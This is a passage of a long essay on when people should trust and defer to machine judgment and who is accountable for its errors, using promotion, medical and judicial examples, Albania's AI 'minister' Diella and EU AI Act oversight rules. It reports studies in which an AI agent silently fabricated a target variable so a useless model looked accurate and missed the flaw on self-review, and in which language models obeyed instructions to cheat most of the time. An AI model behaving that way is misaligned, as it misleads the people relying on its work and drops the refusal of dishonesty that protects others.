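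Nguyen supports his account with a car accident he had, in which another driver swerved into him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and would have given the same estimate of how well-meaning and careful they were. He had lost only the ability to stop worrying about them. He also argues that objects can betray us. Earthquake survivors say that the ground betrayed them, and he compares this to being betrayed by a failing memory, because in both cases something we had made part of our own functioning gave way. Nguyen has picked out a real difference between relying on something warily and relying on it without a thought, even if talk of betrayal by objects is only a metaphor, as he admits some philosophers will say.

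Full deference requires the kind of trust Nguyen describes. If Ruth stops asking whether the system has chosen well, she trusts it as a climber trusts a rope. But Nguyen is describing a state of mind, which people can reach for good or bad reasons. His beginner can't stop worrying about a rope she has every reason to think safe, while another climber may feel calm about one that nobody has inspected.

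Perhaps people who say they trust a machine really trust its makers. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that we can hold designers to account when their products fail us, so anger at a broken phone is really anger at the company. Nguyen replies that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how their products work, so trust in what the makers intended doesn't cover everything the product does. Nguyen adds that a climber wondering about an old rope needs to know what has happened to it since she bought it, not whether the manufacturer was honest.

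Ruth's firm may face a problem like that of the old rope, since the vendor may have tested its system honestly on engineers and sold it to a firm that now uses it on sales staff. Goldberg's suggestion still identifies parties that staff can sensibly trust. The vendor can promise to report known faults, and the firm can promise its staff that it will test the system before using it. Farida could rightly feel betrayed if either broke its promise.

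So a lower error rate is evidence that we can rely on a system, but it doesn't make the system trustworthy in Baier's or Hawley's sense. For a single decision this may be no loss, since something that can't be trusted in this sense can't betray anyone either, and some people turn to AI precisely because they distrust other people. But Farida gives up a person who owed her a careful reading, and whether she minds probably depends on how likely Ruth was to give her one.

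### When deference is justified

The argument for machine judgment depends more on deference than on trust. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained when one person should let another's decision replace their own. He was writing mainly about governments, but his answer applies generally. According to his "normal justification thesis", you should accept an authority if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following it than by deciding for yourself.

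This is close to the premise that we should defer to whoever errs less, but it is stricter in one respect, because the reasons have to be yours. If a system picks the most profitable treatment with perfect accuracy, a patient who wants to get well has no reason to obey it.

Raz also thought that an authority's decision should replace your own weighing of the case, not just be added to it. To see why, suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans and gets 80% right, while a system gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 260 scans. The system will be right on 180 of them and the radiologist on 80. If she overrules the system whenever they disagree, she gets 800 scans right, the same as without it, whereas she gets 900 right if she always defers.

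She can do better still if she knows when to make an exception. Suppose she overrules the system only in the 40 disagreements where she feels surest. If she is right in 30 of them, the total rises to 920, but if she is right in only 10, it falls to 880. Knowing who errs less overall is therefore enough to set the default, but whether to allow exceptions depends on how good she is at spotting them. Most people may be bad at it, as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were.

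Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. If someone adds thirty numbers and exactly one has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total might be off by thousands, and nobody could tell without redoing the sum. Raz left open whether people may disregard an authority's clear mistakes, but he saw that they could do so without redoing its work. A system that recommends promoting someone who has already left the firm has made a clear mistake. A radiologist's hunch that a shadow looks harmless is a competing reading of the scan, and she should overrule the system because of it only if her hunches have a good record.

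Raz added in a 2006 essay that his thesis applies only to matters where getting things right is more important than deciding for oneself. He didn't list these matters, so one has to look at cases.

### A scan, a promotion and a marriage

Hardly any patient values deciding for herself whether a shadow on her lung is a tumour. She wants the right answer, so the exception doesn't apply, and if the system reads scans like hers correctly more often than the radiologist does, she should want the radiologist to defer to it. But counting correct readings treats a missed tumour as no worse than a false alarm, and it usually is worse. The radiologist should therefore be more willing to order another test after the system gives the all-clear than to dismiss its warning.

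Deciding how to treat a tumour, if there is one, is a different matter. A harsh treatment might give the patient some extra months but ruin most of them. Whether she should choose it depends on what she wants from the time she has, and many people would want to make that decision themselves even if a system could predict which choice they would regret less. Raz's thesis and its exception can therefore both apply in the same hospital.

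Ruth's decision falls between these. She isn't deciding about her own life, so her wish to choose for herself carries little weight against Owen's and Farida's interest in a good decision. The Google engineers who refused to hide behind a formula had a better reason, since they were thinking about what they owed the candidates. But that reason is about accountability and dignity, so it doesn't fall under Raz's exception, which is about the value of running one's own life.

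Deferring on the promotion is a problem because nobody can show that the thesis is satisfied. A biopsy will show whether the system was right about a tumour, but there is no way to find out how Farida would have done in the job that Owen got. The system may also work from different reasons than Ruth's, especially if, like Google's formula, it mainly reproduces past promotion decisions. A system could resolve these doubts by doing well over many appointments against a standard Ruth accepts. Until then, she has grounds to treat its choice as a second opinion.

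Suppose Owen is wondering whether to marry, and a system can predict better than he can whether he and his partner will be happy in ten years. If he wants a happy marriage, the thesis might be satisfied. It would still be odd for him to propose because the system told him to, and odder for his partner to find out. Part of what each of them wants is to be chosen by the other. Marriage is also a commitment of the sort Hawley describes, and if Owen lets the system make that commitment for him, he hasn't made it himself.

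In many places people have let their parents choose a spouse, and not all of them regret it, which suggests that the value of deciding for oneself varies between people and cultures. But parents know their child, have to live with the result and can be blamed for it, so deferring to them isn't much like deferring to a score. The exception rules out only deferring to the system, not considering its advice. If the system had a good record of predicting violence and gave a warning, Owen's partner would be foolish to ignore it just because the choice was hers.

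### How people behave

Experiments have produced two seemingly conflicting findings about whether people defer when they should. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called the first one "algorithm aversion". Their participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to bet on a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

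Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could revise the estimate. The measure was how far they moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 60 kg, is advised that he weighs 80 kg and settles on 70 kg, they have moved 10 of the 20 kg towards the advice, which gives a score of 0.5. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Experts in national security, however, discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

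The findings are compatible because participants in the second set of experiments mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail, while those in the first set turned against it after they had. If people expect a machine to be perfect, they will rely on it too readily at first and stop using it too quickly after it makes a mistake. Everett and colleagues likewise report that trust falls fast when an algorithm gets something wrong, especially something people consider easy.

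Knowing that a partner is a machine can also make people less willing to cooperate with it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Bots were better than humans at getting them to cooperate, but lost this advantage when players learned that they were bots, even though the bots' behaviour hadn't changed.

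These experiments used formulas and simple programs, and Everett and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for today's language models. The newer evidence in their review suggests that what people say about AI is a poor guide to what they do with it. In one preprint covering several countries, people said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, yet changed their own judgments by similar amounts after hearing either. Kaiser and colleagues found that strong majorities preferred a human to decide a promotion, but these people might still follow an AI system if one were already in place. Employees may also have little choice. Yasseri and colleagues point out that an organisation's rules can give a machine's recommendations authority, whatever the people following them think.

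Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people worldwide in which almost half were willing to trust AI in general, and respondents trusted it more in health care than in managing staff. That fits what Raz's thesis implies about the scan and the promotion, though the respondents may have had other reasons, such as self-interest. According to the same review, people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they gain from it, so Ruth could learn very little from Owen's satisfaction with a system that promoted him.

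*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people hand over a whole piece of work to AI. In the experiment, 20 professionals at a large technology company had half an hour and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a firm. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated. In earlier trials, an agent that was simply given the instructions had used certain facts about each employee to make up a substitute for the missing record, then used the same facts to predict it. The resulting model appeared at least 90% accurate, but its predictions gave no information about who would really leave.

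Fifteen participants ended up with a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four were experienced with data. Participants who said before starting that they trusted AI more with such work and were more comfortable delegating it tended to feel more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their results were not measurably more complete or more valid.

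With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to stand out from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for others to test. But the 11 unnoticed flaws don't depend on any correlation, and they are a problem for anyone who plans to judge a system by user satisfaction. Seven of the 12 novices also delegated more of the work than they had said they would. Participants who kept more of the decisions understood the result better but finished less of it, so careful users may look less productive to their employer.

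### When reliance is warranted

How much people trust a system evidently doesn't show how much they should rely on it. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a quality of the system and for the user's impression of it. For the impression to match the quality, users need the system's track record on similar cases, knowledge of where it fails and a way to check it.

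A track record has to be longer than most people expect to show that a system is reliable. If a system has made no mistakes in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Thirty decisions without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. A hospital can collect thousands of scans in a year, but Ruth's firm fills only one senior post. The past cases must also resemble the new one, and the system must be the same. If one version of a language model assessed engineers in London accurately, that is weak evidence that the next version will assess sales staff in Leeds accurately.

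An average also doesn't show which groups the mistakes affect. If a system is right about 95% of full-time staff and 60% of part-time staff, and nine in ten employees are full-time, its overall accuracy will be 91.5%. Raz's thesis applies to each group separately, so Ruth could have good reason to defer to the system about one group and none about the other, but only if somebody has measured its accuracy for each. A manager who knows about a fault can work around it even when nobody can fix it, for instance by running each comparison in both orders.

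A check on an AI's output has to be independent of the AI. Two of Ma and colleagues' participants asked the AI to review its own work, and both finished the whole task without finding the flaw. Having a person read the output doesn't help much either if they don't know what to look for. One novice who tried this said she couldn't really pick out issues. In a separate exercise without AI, all 20 participants missed an error that they could have found only by comparing a written claim with the figures beside it.

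Checking every decision would defeat the purpose of having a system, and supervisors who are supposed to do so often fail to correct it. Nguyen's account suggests a more practical arrangement. He imagines a psychologist who studies the failings of human memory all day and still doesn't question her own memory of what she had for breakfast. Similarly, a firm's managers could accept ordinary recommendations without question, while someone else regularly tests the system on invented candidates and has other managers decide a random sample of real cases without seeing its answers. The hospital can compare the system's and the doctors' readings of the scan with biopsies and with what later happens to patients who got the all-clear. Ruth's firm can compare the system's and the managers' promotion decisions only with each other, and would have to decide what to do when the system and three experienced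 managers disagree.

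## Accountability and the human supervisor

Suppose Ruth's firm follows the system's choice over that of three experienced managers, and the senior post goes to Owen instead of Farida. Farida may want somebody to answer for the result. Accountability means having to give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. In practice, this involves telling Farida why Owen got the post, taking the blame if the decision was careless or prejudiced, and repairing the harm, perhaps by paying her or rerunning the competition.

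A shopkeeper who overcharges a customer can explain the mistake, apologise and refund the money within a minute. In larger institutions, different people often do these things, or nobody does. For example, a car insurer pays for crashes it didn't cause, and a jury can convict someone without giving reasons.

A decision system can't pay compensation, blaming it serves no useful purpose, and any explanation it writes may not give the real reason for its decision. Farida therefore depends on the people around the system for accountability, but some philosophers think that in certain cases none of them can fairly be blamed.

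### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Spelled out, the argument has five steps.

1. We can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns gets its rules from data, and may change them while in use.
3. Its makers and users therefore can't fully foresee or control what it does.
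4. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine itself.
5. So when it does harm that nobody could foresee, there is no one to blame.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and the officer who sent it didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

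P.F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggests another reason why we can't blame a machine. If somebody treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if she did it out of contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case, because resentment is a response to the attitude another person has shown towards me. Later philosophers, notably Gary Watson, developed the idea that resentment also demands an apology or a justification from that person, so it makes sense only towards someone who can understand the demand and answer it. A language model could write Farida an apology, but some of the models in Suttle and Lillis's trials changed their verdicts so easily when challenged that they might apologise for a correct decision too.

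The premise about foresight and control is the weakest. We often blame people for taking a risk even if they couldn't foresee exactly what would happen. A man who lets a fierce dog run loose is to blame if it bites someone, even though he couldn't know whom it would bite. Ruth's firm would likewise be to blame if it bought a system without testing it and the system turned out to underrate women. Sparrow's officer also knew that the aircraft might pick the wrong target and sent it anyway.

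This leaves a smaller gap. Even if the vendor and the firm both test the system carefully, it might still mark Farida down because of an odd feature of her file that no reasonable tester would have thought of. She would then lose a job she should have got, though nobody had been careless.

### Three replies

One reply is that the law can make an institution pay even if nobody was at fault. Employers commonly have to pay for their employees' mistakes, and manufacturers for injuries caused by defective products, however careful they were. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who got wrong information about bereavement discounts from the airline's website chatbot. The tribunal found the airline negligent, but the customer didn't have to identify a careless employee.

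The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help Farida. She would have a better chance under discrimination law. In many countries, a practice that puts women at a disadvantage is unlawful, even if nobody meant to discriminate, unless the employer can justify it.

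Making institutions liable therefore works better for repairing harm than for assigning blame. A firm may treat compensation as a running cost and change nothing. But its directors, unlike a machine, can investigate, admit that they chose badly and replace the system, and Farida can demand that they do so.

Another reply is that human decision-makers often escape accountability too. In 1971 an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl was told she was having her appendix out. When she learned the truth and sued, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) that the judge was immune. So replacing a judge with a machine would not always take away somebody to sue. But the immunity protected Stump only from having to pay damages, and people still knew who had made the decision and could condemn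 him for it.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. He considers decisions in which every option leaves somebody with a serious complaint. A doctor with two dying patients and one intensive care bed may feel guilty for years whichever patient she picks. Danaher thinks that handing some such choices to machines could spare people this burden, with fewer drawbacks than pretending there was a right answer or passing the choice to a colleague.

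Danaher's argument is strongest when the patients' claims are about equal, but a coin toss would then spare the doctor just as well. If the claims aren't equal, somebody has to decide whether the system should favour the patient more likely to survive or the one with more years to gain. That is also a tragic choice, though the person making it may be far from the patients. The argument also doesn't extend to ordinary promotions. Ruth has to disappoint either Owen or Farida, but she can still judge their work carefully, and she should feel bad if she doesn't.

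### Cheating through a machine

Even if someone is always held accountable, handing a task to a machine may change how people behave before anything goes wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants for the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant made 35 cents and one who always reported a 6 made 60.

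Some of the 597 people in the first experiment reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report them, and instructed it in one of three ways. The table shows roughly how many were honest.

| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for it to learn from | 50% |
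| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures. More people asked for a lie the less exactly they had to spell it out. The last figure looks worse than it is, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have passed as honest 14% of the time. But the main pattern remained when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

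Employers often instruct decision systems much as the people with the dial did. A firm might ask for the candidates who will stay longest and get a system that marks down women in their thirties, without any manager having to write that rule or admit to wanting it.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for a human agent and for a machine. Participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and asked for no more of it from machines than from people. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%. In a similar experiment on declaring taxable income, the models obeyed about 60% of such instructions. But human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of them across the two experiments, although refusing cost them money.

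Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The sums were also tiny. But the result for the human agents doesn't depend on which models they were compared with. Employees sometimes refuse dishonest instructions, and a firm that replaces them with software loses that protection unless somebody builds it in. The most effective warning that Köbis and colleagues tried was an outright ban on misreporting, placed after the user's instructions, and somebody would have to write a ban like that for every task.

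People also delegate their dirty work to each other. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people choosing someone to make donations for them tended to pick whoever would give least. But the study itself found, as its title states, that delegating decisions to artificial agents made people more cooperative, in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. So delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse, and the dial experiment suggests that how they give their instructions matters a good deal.

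### Less anger at a machine

Institutions often correct a wrong only because people are angry about it. In eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people are less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, 2022). Participants were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, and they gave the company less credit when an algorithm, rather than a person, had reduced inequality.

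The same thing seems to happen with loans. Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, describes an experiment by Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder, psychologists at the University of Zurich. They asked 310 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to read about a bank that screened loan applications by rating them from one to five stars. Applicants with foreign-sounding names got fewer stars than others with similar finances. In one version an employee rated the applications, and in the other an AI system did. Participants were less outraged when the AI did it.

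Half the participants also read an explanation of the bias. They were told that the AI had learned from decades of loans made when people from migrant families earned less, or that the employee had worked at the bank during those decades. Explaining the AI's bias made people even less angry. Giving reasons is part of accountability, but here it seems to have made people less ready to blame, which is another part. A bank that has discriminated might therefore benefit from being very open about how its software went wrong.

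If Strawson is right, people have good reason to be less angry with the software, which showed nobody contempt. They would be making a mistake only if they also excused the bank, which chose the old data and didn't check the results. Evidence on whether people excuse organizations in this way is mixed. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. This conflicts with what Bigman and colleagues found about companies' legal liability. One possible reason is that Dutch people had already seen their government resign in 2021, after the tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

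Participants in the Dutch experiment did assign more responsibility to a public body that developed its algorithm in-house than to one that got it from outside. That could tempt organisations to buy their systems from vendors. But even if Ruth's firm had bought its system, it would still have chosen the product and decided to use it on Farida.

The people who suffer the discrimination may also react differently from students reading about it. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) examined how racial minorities, women and older adults respond when a company's algorithm disadvantages their own group. Members of these groups responded more negatively when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a prejudiced person would, for example by using a postcode as a stand-in for race. They also became more negative towards the company when they learned that the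 algorithm had been trained on unrepresentative data, whereas in the Zurich experiment an explanation about flawed data calmed people down. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different explanations and measured different reactions. But a bank that judged its conduct by the general public's anger could badly underestimate how negatively its rejected applicants react.

### Albania's AI minister

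In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his government and award all public contracts. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* quotes his promise that tenders would be "100%" free of corruption, and adds that the government had given no details about human oversight or the risk of manipulation. Diella had started that year as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

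Rama makes a version of the argument for machine judgment in which the problem is corruption rather than noise. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as saying that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where strictly fair dealing is hard. His worry about officials awarding contracts to people they grew up with is reasonable. But the threat of prison can't deter an AI system either, and the system can still favour a company if the people who write its instructions or the terms of the tender have friends there.

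Many people may share Rama's low opinion of officials. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) surveyed just over 1,000 people in 70 countries and found that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted their elected officials to do so. 35% trusted the companies that make chatbots. More people therefore trusted the chatbot than trusted the companies or officials, even though companies can be sued and officials can be voted out.

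Diella has the title of minister but cannot legally be one, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament. The presidential decree of September 2025 on the new government instead gave Rama responsibility for setting up and running Diella, which makes him politically answerable for the project as a whole. But a year later, Pérez reported that nobody had been named as legally responsible for what Diella does, and that a case about it was still pending before the Constitutional Court. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a named person should be legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

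Diella has so far made few decisions that anyone would have to answer for. Its role in tenders was still in development in September 2026, according to Pérez, so nobody can yet tell whether it would reduce corruption. Rama nevertheless told the UN General Assembly that month that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* describes a video in which the avatar presented a plan to centralise public purchasing. According to the script, Diella had handled over 3 million interactions with users and issued more than 160,000 documents. Those figures measure help-desk work, and the script's only claim about procurement was that Diella was contributing to a reform.

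Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK* reports that they suspect manipulation of high-value tenders and preferential treatment of certain companies. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, an account of an investigation by a network of journalists, states that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders and that there have been no convictions. The allegations may be false, and they don't show that Diella is faulty. But they illustrate why an incorruptible machine isn't enough, since people have to build and maintain it. The case also shows how a person can be held to account, as a court has ordered the agency's former director to report to the prosecutors.

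Another lawsuit concerns Diella's face and voice, which belong to the actress Anila Bisha. She had agreed to their use on e-Albania under a contract that ended in December 2025, and says she never agreed to play a minister. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* lists the defendants as the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and AKSHI. By March 2026, Ta Nea reports, a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let Bisha's €1 million claim go ahead. Bisha could identify defendants to sue, which supports the reply that institutions can be made to pay. A builder who lost a contract because of Diella could also sue the government, but he might find it harder, because he would have to show what was wrong with the decision and there might be no official who knew.

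### A human who can overrule

The usual remedy for all these problems is to put a person in charge who can overrule the system. This is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including ones used for promotions, credit scoring, marking exams and asylum claims. Makers must design these systems so that a supervisor can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supervisor must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority.

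Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The law came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. If Ruth's firm is in the EU, it has more than a year before it must comply.

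A supervisor who meets these requirements may not catch many errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this on 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw a pupil's work, a list showing which of the five answers were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and had to decide what mark the work deserved. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. Others saw work with one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. Half the teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the mark, and half that an AI system had.

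When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks missed the fair mark by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and by 1.6 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

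The 22% has had most of the attention, but the average error of 1.4 points is at least as worrying. Volunteers acting as teachers made that error when checking a colleague's harsh mark, even though the mark was only 3 points out and the list showed the right answer. So people are poor at correcting a mark that someone has already written down, and somewhat worse if the mark is strict and they think a machine wrote it. Real marking is harder because no list shows the right answer, though real teachers know their pupils and have more at stake than these volunteers did.

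"When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Rigissa Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. She may be right, but there is little evidence for this. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers for their opinions of the marker only after the teachers had given their own marks, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when it was harsh. According to the page, younger and more technologically confident teachers were also the most likely to defer. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious about this in their paper, because some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

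The teachers were somewhat reluctant to let AI grade, averaging about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. Article 14's requirement that supervisors remain aware of automation bias may therefore achieve little by itself, since people can be wary of AI in general and still go along with it in a particular case. An explicit warning may help somewhat. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 82% of those who had not been warned. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people who notice a mistake still have to correct it.

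### When a supervisor makes things worse

Like the radiologist, a supervisor can also overrule a system that was right. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is wrong in a share e of cases. The supervisor reverses a share c of its wrong decisions and a share f of its right ones. She improves the results only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If a system is wrong 20% of the time and its human supervisor catches half of its mistakes, she corrects more errors than she introduces as long as she reverses fewer than 12.5% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong only 2% of the time and she still catches half of its mistakes, that limit falls to about 1%. The supervisor therefore has to be more accurate as the system improves, even though she sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

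Experiments fit this reasoning. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published an analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to make a decision, as a supervisor does.

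Those experiments are too old to show how well people work with current language models. Later results give little reason to think that better models have solved the problem. In Ma and colleagues' 2026 study, most of the professionals who built a model with an AI agent missed a serious flaw in the model, and the teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study left much of an obvious mistake uncorrected. But neither study compared people working with AI to AI working alone, so they don't show whether the average loss has grown or shrunk.

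All this would be a reason to remove the supervisor if accuracy were her only purpose. But she may also be there to give Farida an explanation, or to make an exception when a rule leads to a bad result. Those purposes may justify some loss of accuracy in deciding a promotion, but not in reading a scan.

### Blame without control

The supervisor may also take the blame for decisions she could hardly have changed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a supervisor can similarly absorb blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Elish studied accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. She argued that public accounts focused on the operators' errors,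 although automated systems had limited what the operators could see and do.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how this can happen in law. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable and charged the test driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and was sentenced to probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that nearly always works and reacting within seconds when it doesn't, which people are known to do badly.

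Matthias's premise about control is too strict as a general account of blame, but it is useful here. If Ruth has four minutes for each file, can't see why the system favored Owen and has to justify every disagreement to her boss, her power to overrule it is only formal. It would be unfair to close the responsibility gap by blaming her for Farida's result just because she was the person nearest to the decision.

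Ruth's firm could do better by having her write down her own choice and her reasons before she sees the system's recommendation. She would then have something true to tell Farida, and it would be clear whether she had changed her mind. The firm could also test her by occasionally showing her a plainly wrong recommendation, as long as somebody corrects it before it affects anyone. If she lets most of these through, the firm will know that its safeguard doesn't work. If it carries on anyway, its directors can no longer claim that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

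## Dignity and the claim to a human decision

Suppose Ruth's firm has tested its system well, the system has picked the better candidate, and Ruth can truthfully tell Farida why Owen got the post. Farida may still feel that a machine should not have decided her future. People often describe this as an offence to their dignity, which here means a person's standing as someone to be reasoned with and not only processed.

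A complaint about dignity can mean at least three different things. Farida might object that the system treated her as a member of a statistical class, that nobody capable of understanding her had listened, or that the thing judging her could never be in her position. A firm could remedy one of these complaints without remedying the others, and some of them can also apply to human judges.

### Being treated as a statistic

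A risk score is based on how often people with a defendant's recorded traits went on to reoffend. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, mention a defendant from Paris, Texas, whose score depends on how closely his case resembles earlier ones from the same area. They use him to explain how old prejudices get into a score, but he could also object that the court is holding other people's conduct against him. If 300 of 1,000 similar people reoffended, the score puts his risk at 30%, even if he has stopped drinking and cut off the friends he used to steal with.

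Judges also generalise. A judge who thinks a steady job keeps burglars out of trouble is relying on the burglars she remembers, who probably number fewer than 1,000 and whom nobody counted. Predicting what a stranger will do requires assuming something about people like him, so the complaint can't be about generalising itself.

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues, more precisely, that treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her life through her own choices. The defendant's decision to stop drinking is such evidence, and a score with nine fixed factors cannot take it into account. A language model that reads his whole file at least receives this evidence, as does a judge. But if the judge thinks "they all say that", she treats him as a statistic, just as relying on the score would.

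The complaint is stronger when a court has to decide what somebody did, as an example from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) shows. Of 1,000 people watching a rodeo, only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with these numbers as their only evidence. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities. A court that ruled against all 1,000 spectators would make slightly fewer mistakes than one that ruled for all of them. It still seems wrong to make this man pay when none of the evidence is about him in particular.

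So a court isn't always allowed to make the decision with the lower expected error. But this rule limits the evidence that can be used, whether a person or a machine decides. A judge would break it by relying on the head count, while a machine could follow it by considering only a witness who had seen the man climb the fence.

### Being heard

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that courts are special because they let the affected person take part in the decision by presenting evidence and arguments. Jeremy Waldron similarly holds that law respects people by treating them "as though they had a view or perspective of their own to present". Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) quote both philosophers in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* to explain why a correct result may not be enough.

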